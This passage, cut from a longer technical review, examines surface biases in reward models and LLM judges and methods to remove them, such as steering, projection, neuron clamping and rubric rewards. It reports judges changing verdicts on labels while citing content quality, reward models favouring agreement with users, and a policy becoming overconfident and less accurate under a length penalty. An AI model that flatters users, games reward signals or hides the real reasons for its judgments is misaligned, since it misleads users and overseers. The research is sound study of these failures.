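In another control, which bears on whether cues merge, Xu and colleagues steered with the direction for a different cue at the same layer and strength. For three of the four cues (reviewers, extremist author and unreviewed output), the substitute directions had 39–45% of the effect of the cue's own direction and several times the effect of a random one. The comparison is less clear for missing citations, because the two figures seem to come from different methods.

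The researchers conclude that the cues share a small subspace, within which each has its own direction. The shared part could equally be a lowered estimate of quality, since all of these cues lower the score and the researchers fitted each direction on pairs where the score had fallen. They argue against a general "low-quality" direction because cued and plain inputs overlap along the axes where activations vary most. But those axes may mainly reflect the subject of the answer. Finding a quality direction would require comparing good answers with bad ones, which the paper does not do.

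Gupta and colleagues found a similar pattern in models that answer questions. A user's suggested answer and a fabricated earlier answer by the model both push the model towards one option, but their directions in Llama point slightly away from each other, with a cosine of −0.25. Cues that look separate inside the model can still change the answer in much the same way. On Llama, subtracting a bias's own direction corrected 29% of the errors that bias had caused, while directions from other biases corrected 22% and a random direction corrected 1%.

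Their results also suggest that training determines whether a cue affects the answer. In four of the five model families, the cues changed the models' answers less than 5% as often before instruction tuning as after it. In one family, OLMo, the share of known answers that the model switched away from rose from 5% to 58% with the first stage of tuning. The untuned models registered an explicit suggestion to some extent, but seldom changed their answers because of it.

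The size of a penalty also depends on the answer that the cue accompanies. In Xu and colleagues' data, the note about dissatisfied reviewers lowered scores by 2.46 points on commonsense questions and 1.03 on biomedical ones. "[citation needed]" markers had the opposite pattern, lowering scores by 1.25 points on biomedical questions and 0.42 on commonsense ones. The number of citation markers could vary with the subject, but the reviewers' note has the same form in every answer. If the judge subtracted a fixed penalty for each cue, the drop would be about the same in both subjects, so the cue must combine with the content somewhere in the network.

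Some of the best evidence that bias overlaps with sound judgment comes from self-preference, the tendency of judges to favor their own writing. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) separates cases where the judge's own answer really was better from cases where it wasn't. It builds steering vectors from the difference between biased and unbiased choices and applies them at layer 14, among other places. It reports that the vectors changed the outcome in up to 97% of biased cases but also made legitimate choices unstable. If self-preference were a separate signal, removing it should not have affected the legitimate choices.

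A judge's own explanation is unlikely to show whether a surface cue changed its estimate of quality. *The Silent Judge* reports that two judges changed their verdicts when a label described an answer as new or as written by an expert. They almost never mentioned the label, and instead justified the choice by the quality of the content. A judge would probably give such reasons if the label had changed its estimate of quality, but it could also produce them after the fact.

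### Shallow features halfway up an older reward model

In 2024, researchers had already looked for features relevant to reward in a reward model built on GPT-J, a 7B language model. They trained SAEs on six layers between 2 and 20, with about 32,000 features each. They estimated every feature's effect on the reward and checked the top 300 by removing them one at a time. This method ranks features by their influence on the reward, whereas SteerRM ranks them by how reliably they respond to Markdown.

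Many of the influential features looked superficial. One in layer 12 responded to "know" after "I don't", and removing it raised the reward of one answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features penalised repeated text and pieces of web addresses, so an answer with a web address could score lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. The reward rose when the researchers added "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer, or had the model say that it was wrong and the user was right.

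The penalty for web addresses makes sense given the training data. In pairs where only one answer contained "https://", that answer was rejected 940 times and preferred 199 times. As with length, a reward model can lower its loss by learning this rule, even though it is wrong for about one such pair in six.

GPT-J has 28 layers, so layer 12 is a little under halfway up. A feature beyond the first layers can therefore respond to something as shallow as a stock phrase. The feature for "No problem" fired only after a "Thank you", so it depended on the preceding text as well as the phrase itself.

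Much of the reward remained unexplained. Removing the five strongest web-address features didn't close the reward gap between those answers and the fact about Paris, and for most other phrases the researchers could explain only part of the difference. Some features that seemed important, such as those for film titles and famous people, failed when the researchers tested them on new answers they had written. The SAEs also fitted the later layers worse. The researchers suggested that activations there may not be a sum of a few separate features, which would be a problem for any method that tries to remove one cue at a time.

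GPT-J was a weak model even in 2024, and the test answers were short and unusual, so a current reward model may well have fewer such features. Newer work uses SAEs more systematically. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the reward from SAE features, so researchers can trace a score back to a few of them. *What's In My Human Feedback?* applies SAEs to the preference data. In seven datasets, a small number of readable features accounted for most of what black-box models could predict about people's choices.

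### The best layer for detection may be the wrong one for removal

In Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier detected cues best at layers 10 to 15, but subtracting a bias direction worked best at layers 20 to 29. Xu and colleagues suggest that the correction has to come before the last layers finalise the score, but late enough for the direction to include the cue's effect on the score as well as its presence.

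In the later layers, however, an edit is more likely to also remove part of the quality estimate. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that a single difference in activations can reflect several attributes, for example when the preferred answer is both longer and more confident. By layer 25, a direction that separates cued from plain answers may combine the reviewers' note, a lower quality estimate and the resulting lower score. Subtracting that direction from every answer would raise some scores that should be low.

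Xu and colleagues' results show a trade-off of this kind. When they required the corrected scores to keep a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the scores of the plain answers, steering closed 38% of the gap for the reviewers' note, down from 61%, and 42% for missing citations, down from 62%.

Removing a cue in the first layers, before it mixes with other information, avoids this problem but is close to deleting the cue from the text. That would be ideal for a reviewers' note but is less suitable for a cue such as length or proof structure, because later layers may depend on the same information to judge whether the answer is complete. To choose a layer, a developer would have to measure at each depth how much of the bias the edit removes and how well the model still ranks answers that differ in quality but contain no cue.

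## Can the dependence be removed from a finished model?

Retraining a reward model takes new data and computing time, so several groups have tried to correct finished models while leaving most or all of the weights unchanged. *One Bias After Another*, by Daniel Fein, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford University, corrects the vector that enters the reward head, the last possible place to intervene. They tested five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Qwen 0.6B; a Llama-based model from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI); and a much older model based on DeBERTa.

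### Removing one direction at the last layer

The researchers start with pairs of inputs that differ in one cue, such as a concise and a padded solution to the same problem. They average the last token's final-layer vectors for the padded solutions (μ₊) and for the concise ones (μ₋), subtract, and rescale the difference to length 1:

p = (μ₊ − μ₋) / |μ₊ − μ₋|

When the model scores a new answer, the researchers remove the part of the answer's vector h that lies along p, leaving h − (p·h) p. This is called null-space projection, and Mukherjee and Sitaram used it on the length direction in judges. To remove several cues, the researchers first make the cues' directions perpendicular to each other and then subtract the part of h along each.

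As a two-dimensional example, suppose the padded solutions average (4, 5) and the concise ones (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so p = (0.6, 0.8). Let the reward head be w = (2, 1) with b = 0. A correct, concise answer with h = (3, −1) scores 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. A wrong, padded answer with h = (2.6, 1.8) scores higher, at 5.2 + 1.8 = 7.

The correct answer has a component of 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 along p, and the wrong one has a component of 3. Subtracting these components leaves (2.4, −1.8) for the correct answer and (0.8, −0.6) for the wrong one. Their scores are 3 and 1, so the correct answer now scores higher.

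An engineer could get the same rewards by editing the reward head instead:

w′ = w − (w·p) p = (0.8, −0.6)

Applying w′ to the original vectors also gives 3 and 1. So with a linear head, projecting at the last layer amounts to a small change in w.

The edit removes a bonus for the cue if w·p is positive and a penalty if it is negative, so the researchers don't need to know beforehand which way a model is biased. It also makes the average rewards of the two groups exactly equal on the data used to fit p. In the example, the averages go from 13 and 3 to 0.2 each. This equality follows from the algebra, so the informative results are those on other answers and on accuracy.

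### Newer reward models penalise padding

To measure length bias, Fein and colleagues had a small Llama model attempt school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset many times. For each problem they kept one correct and one incorrect solution of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then padded the correct solution to about 477 words. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each reward model preferred the correct solution to the incorrect one, before and after the projection.

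| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Padded correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

DeBERTa shows the well-known length bias. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, and its 83.7% accuracy on padded solutions came from their length. When the projection removed the length cue, accuracy fell back to chance.

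The four newer models have the opposite bias. AllenAI's model preferred the wrong solution 19% of the time when the correct one was concise and 44% of the time when it was padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting for verbosity when they curated the training data. A padded correct solution should still score above a wrong one, even if a reader may well prefer the concise version. Part of the penalty may be justified, because the researchers describe checking the original solutions but not the padded ones, and a small model can introduce mistakes when it adds 300 words.

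This seems to conflict with RM-Bench, where the Llama-based Skywork-V2 model still scored the richer style higher. Its rewards also rise with length on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench, with a rank correlation of 0.27. But long answers in those datasets usually contain more, while the padded solutions repeat the content of a shorter one. A model can reward length in general and still penalise padding, so a single number for its length bias can be misleading.

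The projection closed most of the gap in three of the newer models, but only 2 of 7.5 points in the Llama-based Skywork model. Since the projection equalises the average rewards on the fitting data, the remaining gap must come from differences between that data and the test problems, or from individual solutions that the average doesn't describe.

### Hedging and the order of the options

All five models also penalised expressions of uncertainty. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared them with wrong answers stated plainly. The hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. After the projection, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points.

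Removing the average penalty on hedging revealed that the Llama-based Skywork model had some information about its own reliability, which the penalty had hidden. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, the model had originally ranked the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version over 98% of the time, whether or not it could pick out that answer itself. After the edit, it ranked the plain version higher 65% of the time on questions it got right and 34% on questions it got wrong. This pattern was weaker in school maths, where the Qwen 8B model still ranked plain statements higher 61% of the time when it was wrong.

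The test was easy because it used the same hedging phrase as the fitting data. Fein and colleagues therefore looked at 257 RewardBench 2 cases where the edit changed the preferred answer. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers as somewhat more uncertain than the previously preferred ones (3.29 versus 2.40 out of 10). The direction evidently responds to more than one phrase, though the difference is small.

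Removing a direction completely can also remove useful information. In a related test, the researchers added a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and measured how well the label a model preferred correlated with its accuracy on the question. For the Qwen 8B model, full removal raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For the Llama-based Skywork model, whose preference for confident labels already contained useful information, full removal lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the component left it at 0.35.

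The position bias here is unusual because it depends on the order of the options listed in the question. According to the paper's summary, accuracy shifted by 2 to 28% when the researchers moved the correct option from A to D. The standard deviations in its detailed table start a little lower, at 0.8 points. The projection cut DeBERTa's deviation in school maths from 27.7 points to 4.3. It helped the newer models much less, and the Llama-based Skywork model's deviation rose from 7.6 to 7.7.

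### What the repair costs

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, both after the length projection alone and when the researchers removed length, position and hedging together. Among the newer models, AllenAI's lost the most, falling from 79.8% to 77.9%, while the two 8B Skywork models hardly changed. Fein and colleagues report that every edit passed a statistical test for doing no serious harm. The test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard, so the small measured losses are better evidence that the edits do little harm than the test result is.

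Accuracy also doesn't reflect changes in the scale of the rewards. In the Llama-based Skywork model, the hedging projection reduced the average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy only fell from 89.4% to 89.3%. The size of the gap affects training even when the ranking stays the same. RLHF normally penalizes the policy for drifting from its starting point, and Lamparth and colleagues point out that dividing all rewards by some number has the same effect as multiplying that penalty by the same number. If the edit mostly shrank the rewards, training with the edited model would be like training with a penalty about four times as large. A developer can correct for this by scaling the rewards back up.

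Best-of-N selection is closer to practice than a benchmark of fixed pairs. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each of 512 AlpacaEval prompts and used the reward models to select the best. Among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04 after the edit. The edited models' selections beat the original models' selections in four of five cases, with length-adjusted win rates of 51.5% to 54.4%. AllenAI's model got worse, with a win rate of 46.2%. The researchers fitted new directions on other AlpacaEval prompts for this test, so it doesn't show that the direction from school maths works on open-ended questions.

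On held-out GSM8K problems, the accuracy of the selected solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models changed by at most 0.2 points. Their correlation between length and reward on these problems was initially at most 0.03 in absolute value, so there was little length bias to remove.

### Why agreement with the user is harder to remove

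The same method failed on sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a line such as "I think the answer is B" to questions that a reward model could already answer. When the suggestion was wrong, the models still favoured the answer that agreed with it between 24% (Qwen 8B) and 63% (DeBERTa) of the time, with AllenAI's model at 58%. When the suggestion was right, they favoured it 60% to 99.6% of the time, although the rate should be 100% on questions a model can already answer.

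The researchers then took the average difference between agreeing and disagreeing answers and projected it out. On BigBench, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, the Qwen 8B model then accepted wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it also accepted correct suggestions less often, 16.8% of the time instead of 57.0%. In school maths, the projection made AllenAI's model worse on both measures. It accepted wrong suggestions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%, and correct ones 27.6% of the time, down from 96.3%.

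Subtracting a fixed direction lowers the reward for agreeing with the user by the same rule whether the user is right or wrong. A better correction would have to depend on whether the user is right.

Fein and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is a "high-complexity" bias, entangled with useful signals in the activations, while length, hedging and position are "low-complexity". That may be true, but some of the trade-off would occur in any model. If a reward model is wrong about a question and ignores the user's view, the user can't correct it, and editing its activations can't add knowledge it doesn't have.

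The researchers also ran a test that doesn't depend on whether the repair works. They trained a linear classifier to detect each bias from the final layer, removed the direction it used, and trained another. For length, the first classifier reached an AUC of 0.84 to 1.00 and the second 0.51 to 0.77, so one direction held much of the information. For sycophancy, the first classifier reached only 0.49 to 0.77. However, the comparison is uneven because the length classifier separated long texts from short ones, while the sycophancy classifier had to separate agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one, which requires information about which answer is correct.

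Their other high-complexity bias is a preference for the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how probable the text was under one language model, compared with the median of nine others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but all five reward models gave higher rewards to text that was unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The largest correlation, squared, accounts for about 14% of the variation in reward ranks.

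This may not be a bias. Quality wasn't held fixed, so Qwen2.5-7B may simply assign good answers higher probability. The classifier test doesn't support the "high-complexity" label for style either. Removing one direction lowered the AUC for style in all five models. In four of them it fell to about 0.54, which is closer to chance than most of the length results.

### Holding neurons at their typical values

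Shinoda and colleagues edit the inside of the network. Their method, CIRM, estimates what the rewards would be if two answers matched in length, number of paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type, and the share of words that also appear in the question.

They run a reward model on 500 RewardBench examples and record every neuron at the last token. For each cue, they rank the neurons by how their activation correlates with the amount of that cue, and select the k most positive and k most negative. An automated search chooses k separately for each cue, from seven values between 50 and 5,000. When the model later scores an answer, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples. The comparison between two answers becomes

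r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*)

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and m* stands for the fixed neuron values, which are the same for both. Any influence that runs through those neurons cancels out.

The search selected 21,500 neurons (1.7% of the total) in GRM, the 2B Gemma-based model, and 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX. Most of the neurons that track these cues are in early layers, as the earlier correlations suggested. Those for length are mainly in the part of the attention block that determines what the last token attends to, and those for the other cues are often in the MLPs. However, the published layer counts cover only the 1,000 neurons most correlated with each cue. In GRM, CIRM edited 10,000 neurons for length and another 10,000 for paragraphs, so the counts leave out most of the neurons it changed.

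The edit reversed FsfairX's ranking of the autumn leaves answers, and the true answer now scores 0.06 higher. Gains on benchmarks were very small. RewardBench accuracy rose from 88.96% to 89.13% for GRM and from 86.68% to 86.80% for FsfairX.

The results for policies look better. Shinoda and colleagues used the edited reward models to label preference data, then trained two chat models on it with DPO. In all four combinations, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was higher than with labels from the unedited reward models, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. The ordinary win rate was higher in three of them.

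Weaker surface bias probably doesn't explain all of this. FsfairX preferred the longer answer 63.2% of the time before the edit and 63.4% after it. For bold type, the share rose from 67.1% to 68.3%. The policies trained on FsfairX's labels still improved by 1.7 and 2.4 points, so either the edit helped in some other way or the gain is partly chance. With GRM's labels, the share of longer answers did fall, from 54.9% to 51.7%.

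The effect may be weak partly because CIRM selects neurons by their activity at the last token, while the early layers also process bold type and paragraph breaks at the positions where those occur. If CIRM also edits only the last token, information from the other positions can still reach that token through attention in later layers.

### Correcting the score without opening the model

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, never look at activations. They assume that a reward is the sum of the answer's real quality and a bias that depends only on its length:

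r(x) = r*(x) + b(length of x)

The method estimates b by fitting a smooth curve of reward against length to a large set of scored answers, giving nearby lengths the most weight. It then subtracts the curve's value from each reward. This needs no human labels and takes 30 seconds on an ordinary processor for 300,000 answers.

The subtraction is correct only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Otherwise the curve includes the real advantage of longer answers, and the correction removes that too. Huang and colleagues state this assumption.

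Across 33 reward models, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.293 to 0.023. The best version, which also subtracts a fixed penalty per character before fitting the curve, raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average. A few models got worse, by about a point at most. Applying the same idea to the number of headers, lists and bold phrases raised accuracy by 1.86 points.

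Shinoda and colleagues compared the calibration, the fixed penalty alone and CIRM on RM-Bench. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last two columns give the effects of correctness and style, estimated as for the reward models above.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Correctness (c) | Style (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, unedited | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
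| Fixed length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Length calibration | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| FsfairX, unedited | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Length calibration | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 0.89 | −0.50 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 1.02 | 1.06 |

Accuracy on Easy pairs should fall when the style bonus shrinks, as it did when Sun and colleagues removed formatting features. Shinoda and colleagues instead present the drop on Easy as a drawback of the length corrections and say that CIRM largely avoids such trade-offs. CIRM avoids the drop because it leaves the bonus almost unchanged. Calibration removed nearly all of the bonus in GRM and reversed it in FsfairX, which then favoured the plainer answer. Calibration also weakened the effect of correctness by about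 a tenth in both models.

Lamparth and colleagues examined a less obvious problem with calibration, using the same five reward models as Fein's study. Calibration fits one curve to answers to many prompts, but best-of-N selection compares answers to a single prompt. Suppose two answers to a quick factual question have 100 and 200 words and both earn 1 point, while two essays answering another prompt have 500 and 600 words and both earn 5. Length makes no difference within either pair, but a straight line fitted to all four answers rises by 0.94 points per 100 words. Subtracting that line puts the longer answer in each pair 0.94 points behind the shorter one.

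Something like this happened on AlpacaEval. Calibration reduced the average size of the correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts combined, but within prompts the four newer models then favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original. On GSM8K, the calibrated models selected correct solutions 61.2% of the time, compared with 62.1% without calibration and 62.8% with Fein's projection. The people who developed the projection ran this comparison, using one standard setting for the calibration curve. The problem with combining prompts doesn't depend on that setting, though. Fein's direction avoids the problem on AlpacaEval because it comes from long and short answers to the same prompts.

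### Does a repair at the last layer count against the early-layer claim?

*BiasReducer* (2026) also makes its correction at the very end of the model, editing only the reward head with the formula for w′ above and an adjustable strength. For each attribute, it sets the strength to change rewards as much as possible while keeping the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs within a set limit. On a new dataset without labels, it then applies the edits for the attributes that seem to influence the rewards most. Across five reward models, average accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. Accuracy on Hard pairs alone can't show whether an edit removed a style bonus or reversed it, as calibration did in FsfairX.

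Sun and colleagues gained 7.3 points on Hard pairs by suppressing formatting features in the first ten layers. The two studies used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but edits near the start and at the very end of the network both help.

A projection at the last layer can remove the bias wherever it arises, because everything that affects the reward has to pass through the final vector. It would remove a bonus for bold type that the network computed in layer 2 and carried unchanged to the end, as well as one that first appeared in layer 28. The success of the last-layer repair therefore doesn't show whether the early-layer claim is true. It does weaken a practical argument for the claim, that surface bias has to be corrected where the network first detects the cue.

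The weak effect of CIRM is not strong evidence against a role for early layers, because the neurons that track a cue may not be the ones that influence the reward.

The last-layer results are more informative about whether cues merge with the model's estimate of quality. In most of Fein's models, a single direction at the end of the network contained much of the effect of padding or hedging, and removing that direction reduced accuracy only slightly. These cues could therefore still be separated from the judgment of correctness after passing through every layer. By contrast, either agreement with the user had merged with that judgment, or the models never had the information needed to tell good agreement from bad.

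A researcher could try to locate the source of a bias by applying the same projection at several depths of one reward model, fitting a new direction at each. If removing the padding direction at the last token had no effect at layer 3 but worked at layer 20, the relevant information would have reached that token between those layers. Early layers could still have processed the padding where it occurs, so the researcher would have to repeat the edit at all positions before ruling them out. Even if that early edit failed, a later layer might have recomputed the length from the number of tokens it can attend to, so the failure wouldn't prove that the early layers play no part.

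## Can training prevent the dependence?

Editing a finished reward model leaves the preference data unchanged, so the next model trained on that data will probably acquire the same bias. The bias comes from pairs in which the better answer is also longer or better formatted. Suppose being right adds c to an answer's reward and being the longer of the two adds s. The right answer is also the longer one in the first three invented pairs below, but not in the last.

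| Question | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why do leaves change colour? | Right, 150 words | Wrong, 60 words | c + s |
| Why is the sky blue? | Right, 200 words | Wrong, 90 words | c + s |
| How do vaccines work? | Right, 180 words | Wrong, 70 words | c + s |
| Why do leaves change colour? | Right, 60 words | Wrong, 150 words | c − s |

The loss on each pair is −log σ(gap). On the first three pairs, a reward model that responds only to correctness (c = 2, s = 0) has a loss of 0.13 per pair, and so does a model that responds only to length (c = 0, s = 2). Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions fit the same preference data however large the sample is, so collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't help. On the last pair, the correctness model's loss is still 0.13, but the length model's is 2.13.

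If training starts at c = s = 0, each pair initially raises c by the same amount. The first three pairs also raise s by that amount and the last one lowers it by that amount, so with all four pairs s initially grows half as fast as c. With three pairs of each kind, s wouldn't grow at all. With only pairs like the last one, s would become negative, and the model would learn to penalise length.

In real data, annotators choose the longer answer only somewhat more than half the time, so many pairs already favour the shorter one. The model still gives length some weight, probably because it can detect length much more reliably than correctness. Training can therefore reduce the dependence by making length less predictive or by making the model better at recognising correct answers.

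### Pairs that break the pattern

*RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a way to produce such pairs for a particular reward model. The method first generates explanations of what drives the model's preferences. It then takes human preference pairs and edits each rejected answer as little as possible to add the suspected cue, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. The reward model is then fine-tuned on the new pairs with the usual loss.

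All of these pairs add the cue to the rejected answer. Fein and colleagues suspect that overcorrected data taught newer reward models to penalise padding, and fine-tuning only on these pairs could similarly teach the model to penalise the cue. Mixing in pairs where the preferred answer has the cue would reduce that risk.

*BiasReducer* compares its own method, which edits the reward head, with two kinds of fine-tuning. The first uses ordinary preference pairs mixed with answers rewritten to change a single attribute. The second follows RRM, an existing procedure for making reward models more robust. The table gives percentage accuracy on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

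| Reward model | Original | Rewritten pairs | RRM | Edited head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0 | 61.4 | 65.3 | 66.9 |
| GRM-3B | 48.9 | 50.0 | 52.5 | 54.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6 | 51.7 | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3 | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| GRM-8B | 50.9 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 63.9 |
| Average | 52.5 | 54.5 | 56.8 | 60.8 |

The rewritten pairs raised average accuracy by only 2.0 points, and about 70% of the total gain came from Mistral-7B. Both kinds of fine-tuning slightly lowered InternLM2-7B's accuracy on a second test, made from human votes where style and preference conflict.

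This result is disappointing for the most obvious remedy, but the comparison isn't quite fair to it. The fine-tuning started from finished models, so it had to undo a bonus they had already learned, and the researchers who ran it were developing a competing method. Training on balanced data from the start might work better. Targeted data have also worked well on a narrower problem. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge on solution openings labelled as wrong, which removed most of its remaining tendency to favour near-empty answers.

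### Separating length from quality

ODIN, a method that Lichang Chen and colleagues published in 2024, changes the reward model's output instead of its data. The reward model has two heads that use the same final vector. The sum of their scores is trained to predict people's choices, while extra loss terms push one head's score to correlate with length and the other's to be uncorrelated with it. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy with the other.

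Aiming for no correlation with length makes sense only if longer answers are no better on average, which length calibration also assumes. If some answers are longer because they are more complete, part of the reward for completeness may end up in the discarded head. ODIN deals only with length, so a developer would need more heads for bold type or confident wording. Both heads share the same layers, and the method can work without stopping those layers from detecting length.

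*BiasReducer* acts later than ODIN, after the reward model is trained and before the policy is, so it repairs the bias rather than preventing it from forming. It trains only a small encoder that represents attributes of an answer. For example, one of the encoder's dimensions is trained to track length using natural differences in word count, and pairs of lengthened and shortened answers establish which direction means "longer". The method then uses this dimension to find the edit to the reward head.

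### Rewards built from readable features

A reward model could also be easier to correct if its features were readable from the start. The model in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, called SARM, computes its reward from SAE features. Its developers first train an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, using only the last token of each sentence, so that the features represent whole sentences more than single words. They then remove all the layers above the middle, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the remaining layers and a linear head on preference pairs. The reward is

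r = Σ zᵢ · wᵢ

where zᵢ is the activation of feature i at the last token and wᵢ is its weight.

A 4.3B version of SARM scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8% for an 8B Skywork model from 2024. Replacing the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same size lowered the score to 68.4%, so the pretrained features contribute. SARM's result shows that half a network is enough for a fairly good reward model, but not where an ordinary reward model forms its judgment, because SARM's training can move the necessary processing into the remaining layers.

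SARM uses the ordinary loss on ordinary preference pairs, so it can still give a positive weight to a surface cue that predicts people's choices. But a developer can find that weight and set it to zero. In the paper's demonstration, changing the weight of one safety feature shifted the rewards of safe answers and left other rewards almost unchanged. The main experiments include no similar test for length or formatting.

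Finding the right weight may also be difficult, because GPT-4o wrote the feature labels and some may be misleading. One feature with a positive weight is labelled "Calculations and programming", but two of its three published examples end with "the answer is" and a boxed result. RewardBench's maths pairs often have the same box around the preferred answer. Another feature with a positive weight is labelled "Ethical considerations", but one of its examples only invites the user to ask further questions. Three examples per feature are too few to show that these are surface features, but a developer who relied on the labels would have no reason to check the features.

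### A rubric that can't reward sycophancy

In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution, a written description of good behaviour for its Claude models, into 329 criteria, such as whether an answer overstates its certainty or gives excessively harsh feedback. An LLM judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The experiments use 89 of the criteria, mainly those on which the candidate answers differed.

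To set the initial weights, the researchers prompted Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B to rank candidate answers according to the constitution, then fitted weights that reproduce each model's rankings.

An answer that agrees with the user may be right rather than sycophantic, so the judge compares it with new answers the model gives when the user's opinion is removed from the prompt. If the model's position changes, the original answer gets a higher sycophancy score.

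The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, although the constitution explicitly discourages it. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A normal reward model would spread this incentive over many parameters, but here it was a single number, which the researchers replaced with a penalty. They also fitted a version in which desirable behaviours can't have negative weights and undesirable ones can't have positive weights, so the reward can't directly favour sycophancy however strongly the rankings do.

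To test the penalty, the researchers asked the trained models to rate the same text after the user said they liked or disliked it. Stronger penalties substantially reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, including for arguments, a type of text left out of the training. Some difference remained, partly because the judge sometimes gives a more sycophantic answer a lower sycophancy score. The version with fixed signs gave similar results.

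Fixing the sign controls only whether sycophancy is rewarded directly. Sycophancy can still be rewarded indirectly if the reward favours warmth and warm answers agree with the user more often. A second experiment suggests that leaving the information out of the reward may be more effective. Gaebler and colleagues altered preference labels to favour job recommendations that match gender stereotypes. Policies trained with standard reward models became more biased as the share of altered labels grew, while those trained with rubric rewards changed little. The rubric measures whether a model treats men and women differently, but it cannot represent which gender a job is stereotypically thought to suit, so the reward can learn little from the altered labels.

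Length and Markdown would be harder to leave out this way. Even if a rubric mentioned neither, they could still affect the reward by influencing the judge's score for, say, clarity. The experiments don't test for this, since they cover political lean, helpfulness, harm, sycophancy and gender.

### Shorter answers, more confidence

These remedies change the reward, but what matters in the end is how the policy behaves after training on it. The length penalty that made a small Llama model overconfident is the main example of what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with the 8B Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model, using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. The reward was

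R_new = R − λ · (number of tokens) / 100

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8, and four training runs for each value. The table compares the strongest penalty with no penalty. AUROC is another name for AUC, and here it measures how well stated confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
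| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, and sycophancy did not change beyond the margin of error, but the confidence bias grew. Training without the penalty left the confidence bias and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the changes.

Confidence may rise because the policy is rewarded for dropping hedges. A phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about ten tokens, so omitting it saves roughly 0.8 points at the strongest penalty. Reward models also tend to penalise such hedges.

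The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way, because a policy can sound surer of its guesses without guessing wrong more often. It is also the more serious result, since accuracy fell by 15 percentage points while confidence rose by only 0.04. Shorter answers might leave the model less room to recall or work out the facts. Researchers could test this by asking the policy trained without a penalty to keep its answers to about 170 tokens and checking whether its accuracy falls as much.

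### Why a benchmark can miss the substitution

In theory, a penalty on one feature can change another even if the reward for the second feature stays the same. Under RLHF's penalty for drift, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_start(y | x) · exp(R(x, y) / β)

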